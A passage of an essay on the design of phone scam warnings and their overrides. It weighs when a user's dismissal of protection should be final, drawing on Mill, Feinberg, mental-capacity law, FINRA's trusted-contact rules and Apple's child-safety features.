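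### What each kind of override can do

An override lets people correct the software's mistakes, but a fraudster can also ask a victim to use it. Kim and colleagues noted that a caller can answer a warning about fake prosecutors with more legal threats or forged court documents. A caller who can do that can also talk someone through an override menu. The table compares seven features by how well they resist this pressure and by their drawbacks in ordinary use.

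| Feature | Error it corrects | Who bears the cost | With a fraudster coaching the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tap dismissal | A single false alarm | Almost nobody on an honest call | Fails, because the caller can ask for the tap |
| Switching off for one call | Repeated false alarms in that call | Anyone who gets a dangerous request later in the call | Fails, and silences later warnings too |
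| Exempting saved contacts | False alarms about friends and family | People whose friends' numbers a thief fakes | Fails once the user saves the caller's number |
| Stated reason | A tap made without thinking | People who find it hard to read or type during a call | Mostly fails, because the caller can supply the reason |
| Delay | A hasty decision | Anyone with urgent and honest business | Fails if the caller stays on the line |
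| Confirmation after hanging up | A false alarm, or misplaced trust in the caller | Honest callers, and customers waiting in a bank's phone queue | Usually works if the user finds the number herself |
| Record to review later | A mistake that nobody noticed during the call | The other person, whose privacy it affects | Works after the call, unless the user deletes it |

Users should still be able to dismiss a warning with one tap, because most alarms may be false. But Google labels its button "Not a scam", which the user may not know to be true. "Continue call" would describe what the button does and let her carry on while still in doubt.

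The button also has to suit people who can't see it. Before their main study, Sharevski and colleagues tried a spoken warning that asked people to press one to continue the call or zero to end it. Pilot participants rejected it because people might mistake the instruction for part of the scam, and they wanted the warning in a different voice from the caller's. One person in the main study suggested recording the warning in the user's own voice because a scammer couldn't easily imitate it, though AI voice cloning has made this approach less safe.

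A user also needs to know who is calling before deciding whether to override a warning. Some screen readers read out a "Scam Likely" label but not the caller's number, so a blind person couldn't tell that a wrongly labelled call came from someone they knew. Phones should always give the caller's number or name along with the warning.

Switching detection off for a whole call is useful when a long, honest conversation about a debt keeps setting it off. But a user tends to do this early, before the caller has asked for anything, and the request that most needs a warning may come 20 minutes later. A phone could stop repeating the warning she has dismissed but still warn her about a new kind of request. If she has dismissed a warning about an identity check, for example, she would still get one when the caller asked her to move money. This would bring back a few false alarms, but far fewer than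 restarting detection with no record of what she had dismissed.

Exempting saved contacts removes protection from the calls people are least likely to question, because people trust a familiar name more than a warning. In the diary study by Munyaka and colleagues, most of the spam-labelled calls that people answered appeared to come from a saved contact. Some participants assumed the label was a mistake. One got spam warnings on calls from her husband's number and asked how she was supposed to know they weren't from him.

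An origin check catches most faked numbers, but it doesn't stop a fraudster whose number the user has saved. A phone could wait a few weeks before exempting a new contact, which would stop a caller who says "save my number" and asks for money the same afternoon. A romance scammer would wait longer than that, and a friend with a new number would set off false alarms during that time.

Giving a reason with a warning can help people dismiss a false alarm or heed a correct one. If the phone warns, "This caller asked you to pay a fee to change a booking", a traveller who is changing a flight can see the mistake at once. A bare "Likely scam" gives her nothing to check. Kim and colleagues go further by predicting what the caller will say next. If the phone warns that he will soon ask which banks she uses, and he does, the caller will find that harder to explain away than a general warning.

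Asking the user why she wants to override a warning is weaker protection, because a caller can tell her what to choose. It may still help if her answer changes what the phone does next. If she picks "I rang them", the phone could let her continue immediately, since it can confirm that she dialled the number, though she may have got it from a fake advertisement. If she picks "It's my bank", the phone could show a button for ringing the bank. She shouldn't have to type her answer, which is hard while someone is talking. Nobody seems to have tested this on live calls.

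The evidence for slowing people down is thin. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (Anagha, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people at an Indian university about suspicious job offers. Four of the 11 people who described time pressure had paid, compared with none of the 26 who didn't. But the paper elsewhere gives the number who paid as 16, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it. In the survey reported by Finextra, 75% of British adults doubted that holding some payments for up to 72 hours prevents fraud. That is only an opinion, and people who have never been defrauded may not know what would have stopped them.

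What happens during the delay matters more than its length. If the caller stays on the line during a two-minute countdown, he has two more minutes to reassure her. A shorter pause that starts when the call ends gives her time on her own. Android's locks on risky settings have the same advantage.

Of these features, only confirmation after hanging up gives the user new evidence. Participants in Sharevski and colleagues' study already did this, ringing back their bank or a government agency on a number they knew. It protects a coached user because the fraudster can't control what her bank says, as long as he didn't give her the number. The phone could help by dialling a verified number itself. The fraudster can still try to keep her from ringing, perhaps by telling her that the bank's staff are under investigation. A good warning would mention that trick in advance.

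Ringing back to check a caller's identity works best for organisations with published numbers. A woman who has met a man online has no independent number to call, and ringing the one he gave her doesn't confirm who he is.

Kim and colleagues propose letting people scroll back through the predictions after a call to see whether they came true. A woman who overrode a warning might then realise her mistake and ring her bank while it could still stop the payment. This record would also let a wrongly flagged clinic find out what had triggered the warning.

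A record of the time, the number, the type of request and the user's choice would usually be enough, without the conversation itself, and the phone could delete it automatically after a month. One participant in Sharevski and colleagues' study would accept detection only if the phone deleted the data within 15 or 30 days. Even this limited record could expose someone whose partner checks her phone, so she should be able to turn recording off. The phone could refuse deletions until the call ends, so that a fraudster can't get the user to erase the evidence during the call.

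### The same call from a thief and from the bank

Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher, answers a call from a number she hasn't saved. A man says that he works in her bank's fraud department, that someone has just tried to spend £900 on her card, and that he needs to check a few details. Her phone sounds a tone and shows a scam warning.

In the first version, the caller is a thief. He tells her that the bank's security calls often set off that alert and asks her to dismiss it, which she does with a tap. Ten minutes later he says her savings are at risk too and asks her to move them to a new account. The phone warns her again, but he has an answer for this alert as well. If she can dismiss it with just a tap, she may well send the money. If she hangs up and rings the number on her card, the bank tells her that nobody there called her and that there was no £900 payment, so she keeps her savings.

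In the second version he does work for the bank. He uses the same opening words, so her phone gives the same warning. He says she can ring the number on her card instead if she prefers. She taps to continue and tells him the £900 payment wasn't hers, and he cancels the card. The call takes three minutes. If the phone had made her hang up, she would have had to find her card, wait in a queue and explain everything to someone else, and the thief could have gone on using her card in the meantime.

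When the first alert appears, Ruth believes the same thing whether the caller is her bank or a thief, and she sees the same override button. The button is therefore equally easy to press in both cases, and making it smaller or slower hinders her equally in both.

Her tap reveals little about whether a call is a scam. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 9 of every 100 alerts concern real scams. If 80% of people on honest calls and 60% of people on scam calls tap to continue, about 73 honest calls and 5 scams go on. Scams then make up about 7% of the calls, down from 9% before anyone tapped. A call to the bank separates the two groups far better, because the bank can confirm the honest calls and will confirm none of the scams. But if ringing back takes ten minutes, the people on the 91 honest calls lose about 15 hours between them.

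That is a lot of effort just to continue a conversation, though it is little effort to protect someone's savings. The override should therefore depend on what the caller asks for. One tap should be enough to go on talking. If the caller asks Ruth to move money, read out a security code or install an app, the phone should urge her to hang up and ring the organisation herself, and her bank could hold a payment to a new account until the call is over. The honest clerk only needs to cancel a card, so Ruth can continue his call with one tap. The thief has to make one of the riskier requests to get what he wants, and that request triggers the harder step.

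Some honest callers would set it off too. A solicitor might ring to ask for a house deposit that day, and Ruth would have to hang up and call the firm's office before paying. A ten-minute delay is reasonable for a payment of that size, especially as fraudsters also send false invoices for large bills.

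## When a user's refusal of protection should not be final

If Ruth's phone makes her hang up before she sends a large payment, she loses ten minutes but can still decide to send it. Some victims then send the money anyway. Stopping them means overruling adults about their own money. The usual defence of doing so is that a deceived person hasn't really chosen what she is about to do.

### Mill's bridge

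That defence goes back to the unsafe bridge in Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill thought a bystander could pull back a man who didn't know the danger "without any real infringement of his liberty". But if the bridge was merely risky, Mill thought the bystander should normally just warn him, because only the man himself could judge whether his reason for crossing was good enough.

Most scam alerts identify only a risk, because a detector can only estimate the probability of a scam. But when a caller claims to be from a bank and the bank's own app replies that nobody there is calling, the phone has evidence about as good as that of the bystander in Mill's *On Liberty* who knows a bridge is unsafe and sees someone about to cross it.

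Mill's remarks on poison, a few lines later, apply better to an ordinary warning. He accepted laws that make shops label poisons, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that a substance is poisonous. By that reasoning, a warning doesn't wrong even a user who would rather not see it. But the reasoning depends on the warning being true, as a poison label always is. A user whose phone repeatedly flags her dentist's calls as fraud can reasonably want no more warnings.

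### Ignorance or choice

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and nobody is forcing him. It becomes less voluntary with compulsion, misinformation, excitement, clouded judgement or immature reasoning. A man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs because he thinks it is salt hasn't chosen to poison himself.

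Feinberg imagined a patient, Richard Roe, who asks Dr Doe for a drug and is refused because it will harm him. If Roe replies that the drug is harmless, Feinberg would let the state stop him, since he is wrong about a medical fact and hasn't chosen the harm. If Roe says he wants the harm, the state may stop him until he convinces an impartial panel that his choice is voluntary. If he says the pleasure is worth the risk, the state should normally leave him alone, unless the bargain is so bad (an hour's mild euphoria and then a painful death) that it casts doubt on his state of mind.

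A woman who dismisses an alert because she wrongly believes "it really is my bank" is like Feinberg's Roe when he thinks the drug is harmless. A man who knowingly risks £500 on someone who is probably a crook is like Roe when he wants the drug for the pleasure, and under Feinberg's test he may take that risk.

Feinberg assumed that a doctor knows more about drugs than the patient does, but a scam detector may have less information about a call than the user, who might recognise the voice or have been expecting the call. If nine alarms in ten are false, people who dismiss them are usually right. An alert alone therefore can't justify presuming that the user is mistaken. That takes better evidence, such as the bank's denial that it made the call or a police report on the account about to receive the money.

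### After she has been told

Most victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, a common scam, seem to be misinformed rather than reckless. In Operation Level Up, the FBI searches complaints for people who are currently being defrauded this way and contacts them. According to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's staff report *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026), the FBI had notified more than 8,100 victims by the end of 2025, and 77% of them had been unaware of the scam. Some were about to sell their homes or empty their retirement accounts.

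The programme saved victims an estimated $511 million, which suggests that telling people they are being scammed often works. The staff report doesn't give the number of victims who kept paying after the FBI contacted them, which matters most for deciding whether a second refusal should count. The FBI also referred 80 victims to specialists for suicide intervention. Bad news of this kind needs to come from a person rather than a "Likely scam" label.

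A victim's second refusal of protection deserves respect only if someone has properly explained the deception to them. Sharon Brightwell, an 82-year-old in Florida, gave a courier more than $15,000 after a crying caller with a cloned voice convinced her that her daughter had been in a car accident and needed bail. A red icon could have marked the call as suspicious, but she learned it was false only when she spoke to her real daughter.

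A clear warning needs evidence that the user can check for herself, with the caller off the line. She must also be able to understand the warning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Mill's bridge example, a man about to cross an unsafe bridge speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him, so a soft paternalist would hold him back. The user also needs time. An hour may be enough for her to stop believing a fake bank clerk, but she will need longer if a scammer has courted her for two years.

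A user may still want to pay after a full warning. On Feinberg's reading, Mill would let her, just as he would let a man who has been fully warned cross an unsafe bridge. But in Feinberg's own example, Dr Doe tells Roe that a drug is harmful, Roe doesn't believe it, and the state steps in anyway. A person who hears the truth and rejects it can still be acting in ignorance. This seems to have been true of the woman in Singapore who kept sending money to a man on an oil rig after the police and her family had told her he was a fraud.

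Without some limit, this reasoning would let officials overrule anyone who disagrees with them about a fact. People pay faith healers and buy hopeless shares even after hearing excellent evidence against both. As a safeguard, Feinberg requires that the person be able to rebut the presumption before a tribunal, which decides whether the choice is really hers, not whether it is wise.

Feinberg's later work added a sliding scale. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that a choice has to be "voluntary enough" and that the standard rises with the size and permanence of the harm. A hasty decision may be voluntary enough for a £20 gift but not nearly enough for the sale of a house.

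Arneson sees two opposing objections to this view. The first is that some people are impulsive by character and proud of it, so it is odd to call their impulsive choices less their own. Countries keep their sovereignty even when they base their policies on delusions, and Arneson asks why a person should be different. The second is that when the interference is slight and the person's whole future is at stake, it is fanatical to stand back merely because the choice was voluntary. He finds the second objection more convincing. It fits a one-day hold on a transfer of someone's life savings well, but not months of blocked calls, which are no longer a slight interference.

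A phone company should treat a properly informed second refusal as final. Its software can't distinguish a user who doesn't believe the evidence from one who believes it but accepts the risk, and the company has no tribunal to consult. If anyone is to override that refusal, it should be a bank or a public authority that can show its evidence and has to hear an appeal within a fixed time.

### A partner the family distrusts

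Abigail Ruvalcaba, a 66-year-old Californian, fell in love with a scammer who posed as the soap opera actor Steve Burton and sent her deepfake videos of him. According to the Senate committee's staff report, she sent the scammer more than $81,000, sold her condo far below its value and passed on most of the proceeds.

Ruvalcaba's case can be compared with that of Helen, an invented woman of the same age whose boyfriend lives two streets away. He is who he says he is, but he is hopeless with money and still owes some to two former girlfriends. Helen knows this and lends him £10,000. Her children are as appalled as Ruvalcaba's family could have been.

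In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by a person's own standards from those that are mistaken only by someone else's. Ruvalcaba's judgement was mistaken by her own standards, because she wanted a life with a particular man and her money went to a stranger. Helen may care more about company than about leaving an inheritance, in which case her children can argue with her about her priorities but have no deception to correct.

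Helen's case can become more like the other woman's. If Helen's boyfriend invents a tax bill to get the loan, he has deceived her too, even though he is real. If he threatens her, her consent is worth little. A romance-fraud detector would find much the same pattern in both women's messages: affection, then a crisis, then a request for money. That pattern may justify a warning, but it can't justify a block, because the facts that distinguish the two cases are mostly outside the messages.

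### Capacity for one decision at a time

The argument changes when illness or injury has affected a person's ability to decide. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs these cases for people aged 16 and over. Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out the Act's opening principles. Others must assume a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. They must take all practicable steps to help him decide before treating him as unable to, and they can't treat him as unable merely because his decision is unwise. If he does lack capacity, whoever decides for him must act in his best interests and look for the least restrictive option.

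Under the Act, a person lacks capacity to make a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, weigh it, or communicate a decision. Capacity can differ from one decision to the next. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who can't decide about complex finances but can choose what to buy at the local shop. The guide also warns that a diagnosis alone doesn't prove incapacity.

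A person's ability to make decisions can differ greatly from one area of life to another. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *EG and JM v P* (2025), court-appointed deputies manage a young man's very large compensation fund and pay him allowances, but he otherwise lives independently and has had a long relationship and a child. The law firm Nelsons likewise notes in *Preventing A Predatory Marriage* that someone who can't manage her finances may still be able to decide about marriage, contact with other people or where to live.

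Blocking a payment and blocking a caller take away different decisions. A father who can't judge an investment may still be able to decide whom he talks to. His family might need a court's authority over his savings but have no good reason to interfere with his calls.

The Act can't be used to protect a healthy person who has believed a good liar, because being fooled, even repeatedly, is not an impairment of the mind. The High Court has a separate power to protect adults who have capacity but whose freedom to choose has been overridden by coercion or undue influence. That power is for serious cases, and a judge hears evidence before using it, which a phone can't do. A phone also should not try to diagnose its owner. Inferring dementia from repeated questions or missed calls would be a medical judgement that the owner didn't ask for when they turned on scam warnings.

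### Helping someone decide

Supported decision-making means helping a person make his own decision instead of making it for him. Suppose a man with early dementia keeps dismissing scam alerts. His niece could sit with him in the morning, when he is most alert, and go through two or three calls from the past week. She could replace "suspicious activity detected" with "this man asked you to buy gift cards". He might then choose a rule for himself, such as talking to anyone he likes but calling her before he pays a stranger.

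Some people will still want to pay the scammer. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2024) discusses *Re EAD*, a 2023 case from the Australian state of Victoria. EAD, who lacked capacity to manage her finances, spent her whole allowance on people who pretended to be her friends or lovers. Others had told her about the deception and offered her other company, but she wanted to continue the contact. The tribunal accepted that she seemed to get real pleasure from it and that losing it would hurt her.

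Victorian law lets a decision-maker override a person's wishes only when this is necessary to prevent serious harm. EAD's administrator therefore let her spend A$150 a fortnight as she wished, even if scammers got all of it. The administrator put the rest of her income towards her needs and savings and checked any request for more, which limited what scammers could take to A$3,900 a year. The tribunal approved this arrangement.

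39 Essex Chambers thinks that deputies in England and Wales could do the same, although their law puts less weight on a person's wishes. The arrangement also suggests a better response for banks and phone companies than cutting off contact. If the harm comes from the payments, a cap on payments deals with it and lets the person continue her conversations. However, a cap still lets some money reach criminals, who may use it to defraud other people, and someone trustworthy has to control the rest of the person's money.

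### Age is a poor test

Poor judgement about scams may be an early sign of cognitive decline, appearing before anyone has a diagnosis. In *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Patricia Boyle and colleagues (2019) followed 935 older Americans who had no dementia at the start. Over about six years, 151 developed Alzheimer's dementia, and participants who were less alert to scams at the start were more likely to develop it. But the study measured awareness with a short questionnaire and did not count who lost money.

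Herrera and colleagues cite other studies that tie susceptibility to cognitive decline, social isolation and a greater tendency to trust, and conclude that older adults are particularly vulnerable. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues say in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) that older people are not inherently more vulnerable, though some scams target them specifically.

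Decline becomes more common with age, so a larger share of 80-year-olds than of 40-year-olds is at risk, but that doesn't mean any particular 80-year-old is. Loneliness and grief can make people trust a stranger at any age, and the Singaporean who tried to borrow from his parents for a dating-app investment was 33.

An age limit would restrict some people who can judge the risk themselves and miss some who can't. A rule that took away the right to override protection at 75 would insult a 76-year-old retired fraud investigator and do nothing for a 58-year-old man with early dementia. Using age to decide who gets an extra offer of help is more defensible, because people can easily decline an offer they don't want.

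### What older people say they want

LaRubbio and colleagues held six focus groups in February and March 2025 with 37 people aged 70 to 94, all from one independent living facility in the northeastern United States. The groups discussed deepfake scams, in which a caller might imitate a grandchild's voice. Some participants couldn't believe they would fall for one. Others were frightened, especially if they had lost money before, and one of them worried about pressing the wrong button one day.

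Much of their protection came from relatives. A grandson had advised one participant to let unknown callers leave a message. Several families had agreed on code words. When a caller claimed to be another participant's grandson, she asked which of her three grandsons he was, and he hung up. Many said they would ring a family member to check a story, though some pointed out that this fails if nobody answers.

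Participants said that ignoring strangers had made them miss important information, including urgent medical messages. These are the people whom relatives most want to protect from unknown callers, and they had already learned that crude protection can keep out messages they need.

*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews evidence on how much control older people want over AI assistants, mostly ones for health. Many preferred an assistant that waited for them to ask. Some liked reminders but insisted on being able to turn them off. They also wanted to be able to switch off the whole system and oversee what it shared about them, particularly with healthcare providers. One wanted the assistant to tell others that she was "a happy person", which suggests that people care how a report portrays them as well as who receives it.

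No one in either source was asked whether a phone should ever overrule them. The focus groups left out people too ill to live independently, for whom the question is most pressing. Still, the participants wanted family help they had arranged beforehand, and the people in An's review wanted a working off switch. Both wishes count against letting a relative change the phone in secret.

### When a daughter sets up the phone

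Apple's Call Screening has an ordinary setting that questions unknown callers and a stricter one that sends them all to voicemail. A daughter holding her father's unlocked phone could choose either setting for him within a minute.

If the father has the mental capacity to decide, the decision is his, and his daughter has no authority to make it for him just because they are related. She can show him how screening works, suggest a week's trial and teach him to turn it off. If he says no, she has to accept it, just as she would have to if he refused a stairlift.

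If he can't make this decision even with help, the principles of the Mental Capacity Act favour the ordinary setting. He would still see who was calling and could answer. Sending every call from an unsaved number to voicemail would be harder to justify, because hospitals often ring from such numbers and a man with memory problems may never play the message.

Call Screening sends the daughter no reports, which makes it safer than a product that would show her his calls. But controlling who can ring someone still gives a person power over them. Suppose a son lives in his mother's house and spends her pension. He could silence unknown numbers and delete her sister and her bank from her contacts. If a social worker rang to check on her, the call would go to voicemail, and the son could tell everyone he was protecting her from scammers.

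Phone makers can't tell whether a son who changes his mother's phone settings means well, but they can make his changes visible to her. The phone could show her a plain message every month, such as "Calls from unsaved numbers go to voicemail. Keep this?" She should be able to answer without a password he set. The message won't help someone who is too frightened to touch the settings, but it would reveal changes that a relative hoped she wouldn't notice.

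### A contact named in advance

American brokers have a more careful way of involving a third person. Rule 4512 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, requires a broker to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, aged 18 or over, for each individual customer's account. The customer can decline and still open the account. The broker may tell the contact about possible financial exploitation or ask about the customer's health, but being named doesn't allow the contact to trade or withdraw money.

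Rule 2165 allows a broker to place a temporary hold on a payment or a securities transaction if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer financially. The rule covers only customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The broker has two business days to notify the trusted contact and everyone authorised to trade on the account, though it can leave out anyone it reasonably suspects of the exploitation. Under amendments that took effect in 2022, a hold can last 15 business days, then 10 more if an internal review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if the broker has also reported the matter to a state authority.

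| | FINRA's rules for brokers | A possible version for phones |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the contact | The customer, who can decline | The user, in private, and she can decline |
| What triggers a message | A reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the customer | Strong evidence, such as a bank's denial, and never a single alert |
| What the contact learns | Possible exploitation and related concerns | A request to ring her, with no words from her calls |
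| What the contact can do | Talk to the customer and the broker | Talk to the user |
| If the contact is the abuser | The broker can leave that person out | The user can remove the contact without the phone telling that person |

The first row of the table provides most of the moral justification. A woman who names her brother as a contact at 60, and asks her phone to alert him if she ever seems to be in the middle of a fraud, has consented to that alert. Arneson notes that on Feinberg's view a person's past choice may rightly bind her present one. Even if she is furious with the phone at 70, it is still carrying out her own instruction. But she must also be able to cancel the alert, and a fraudster would tell her to cancel it. Delaying the cancellation by a few days would hinder him, but it should take effect immediately for anyone who says she is afraid of the contact. Fraudsters would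 learn to exploit this exception too, but it is still worth having because it keeps an abuser from receiving alerts.

Mill came close to this idea. He suggested that sellers of poison record the buyer's name and purpose, and perhaps require a third person to be present, to make it harder to buy poison for a murder. He wanted to protect the murderer's victim rather than the buyer, but he thought the procedure would hardly burden an honest customer. A phone call to a brother the user has chosen is a similar burden.

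The rules for brokers depend on employees who can ask questions and exercise judgement, which phone software lacks the training and time to do. The age threshold of 65 is also crude, but it does less harm in these rules than it would in a phone, because a broker still needs a specific reason to suspect exploitation before placing a hold.

### Children and nude pictures

For children, the third person is usually a parent whom the child didn't choose. In August 2021, alongside its plan to search photo libraries for abuse images, Apple announced a feature for the Messages app on children's accounts. The phone would blur nude pictures and warn children before they viewed or sent one. Parents of children aged 12 and under could also ask to be notified if the child went ahead, and the phone would tell the child this beforehand.

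More than 90 civil society groups objected in an open letter that month. They said the design assumed that the adult on the family account was the child's parent and that the two had a healthy relationship. They warned that an abusive adult might run the account, and that gay or transgender children with hostile parents would be at particular risk. Apple dropped the notification before releasing the feature in the United States that December.

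Apple has since extended the feature, now called Communication Safety, to videos, AirDrop transfers and FaceTime. With iOS 26, released in September 2025, Apple turned it on by default for teenagers aged 13 to 17 as well as for younger children. The analysis happens on the device, and neither Apple nor the parents get a report. The phone blurs the picture and shows an explanation of why it might be harmful, with an option to message a trusted adult. A teenager can still choose to view the picture.

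The child therefore chooses whether to involve an adult, and which one. This fits the findings of *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (Wen, Liu and Yao, 2025), a study of 13 American parents and their children, aged 13 to 15. The children wanted a say in how safety information reached their parents. Parents and children both wanted to keep talking directly rather than leave it to software. Wen and colleagues recommend "conversational consent" and selective sharing, so that what a child tells one AI assistant doesn't automatically reach the rest of the family. The study is weak evidence about homes where parents and children barely speak, because it included so few families and all of them were willing to spend two hours discussing the subject together.

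A teenager's refusal should count for more than a small child's and less than an adult's. Feinberg listed immature reasoning among the things that make a choice less voluntary, so an AI needn't show a nine-year-old a stranger's picture just because the child wants to see it. But he also thought that even children must stop being treated as children after a certain point, or they will never learn to judge for themselves. The Mental Capacity Act presumes that young people in England and Wales can make their own decisions from the age of 16.

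The kind of protection the teenager refuses matters as much as her age. A parent can reasonably insist that warnings stay on for a 14-year-old, because a warning only delays her for a moment. Her objection to a report to her parents is much stronger, because they can't forget what they have learned, and she may know something about them that Apple doesn't. If an adult is blackmailing her with a picture, she needs help quickly and may be too ashamed to ask. The phone can offer to contact a helpline, a teacher or an aunt before it suggests her parents, and leave the decision to her.
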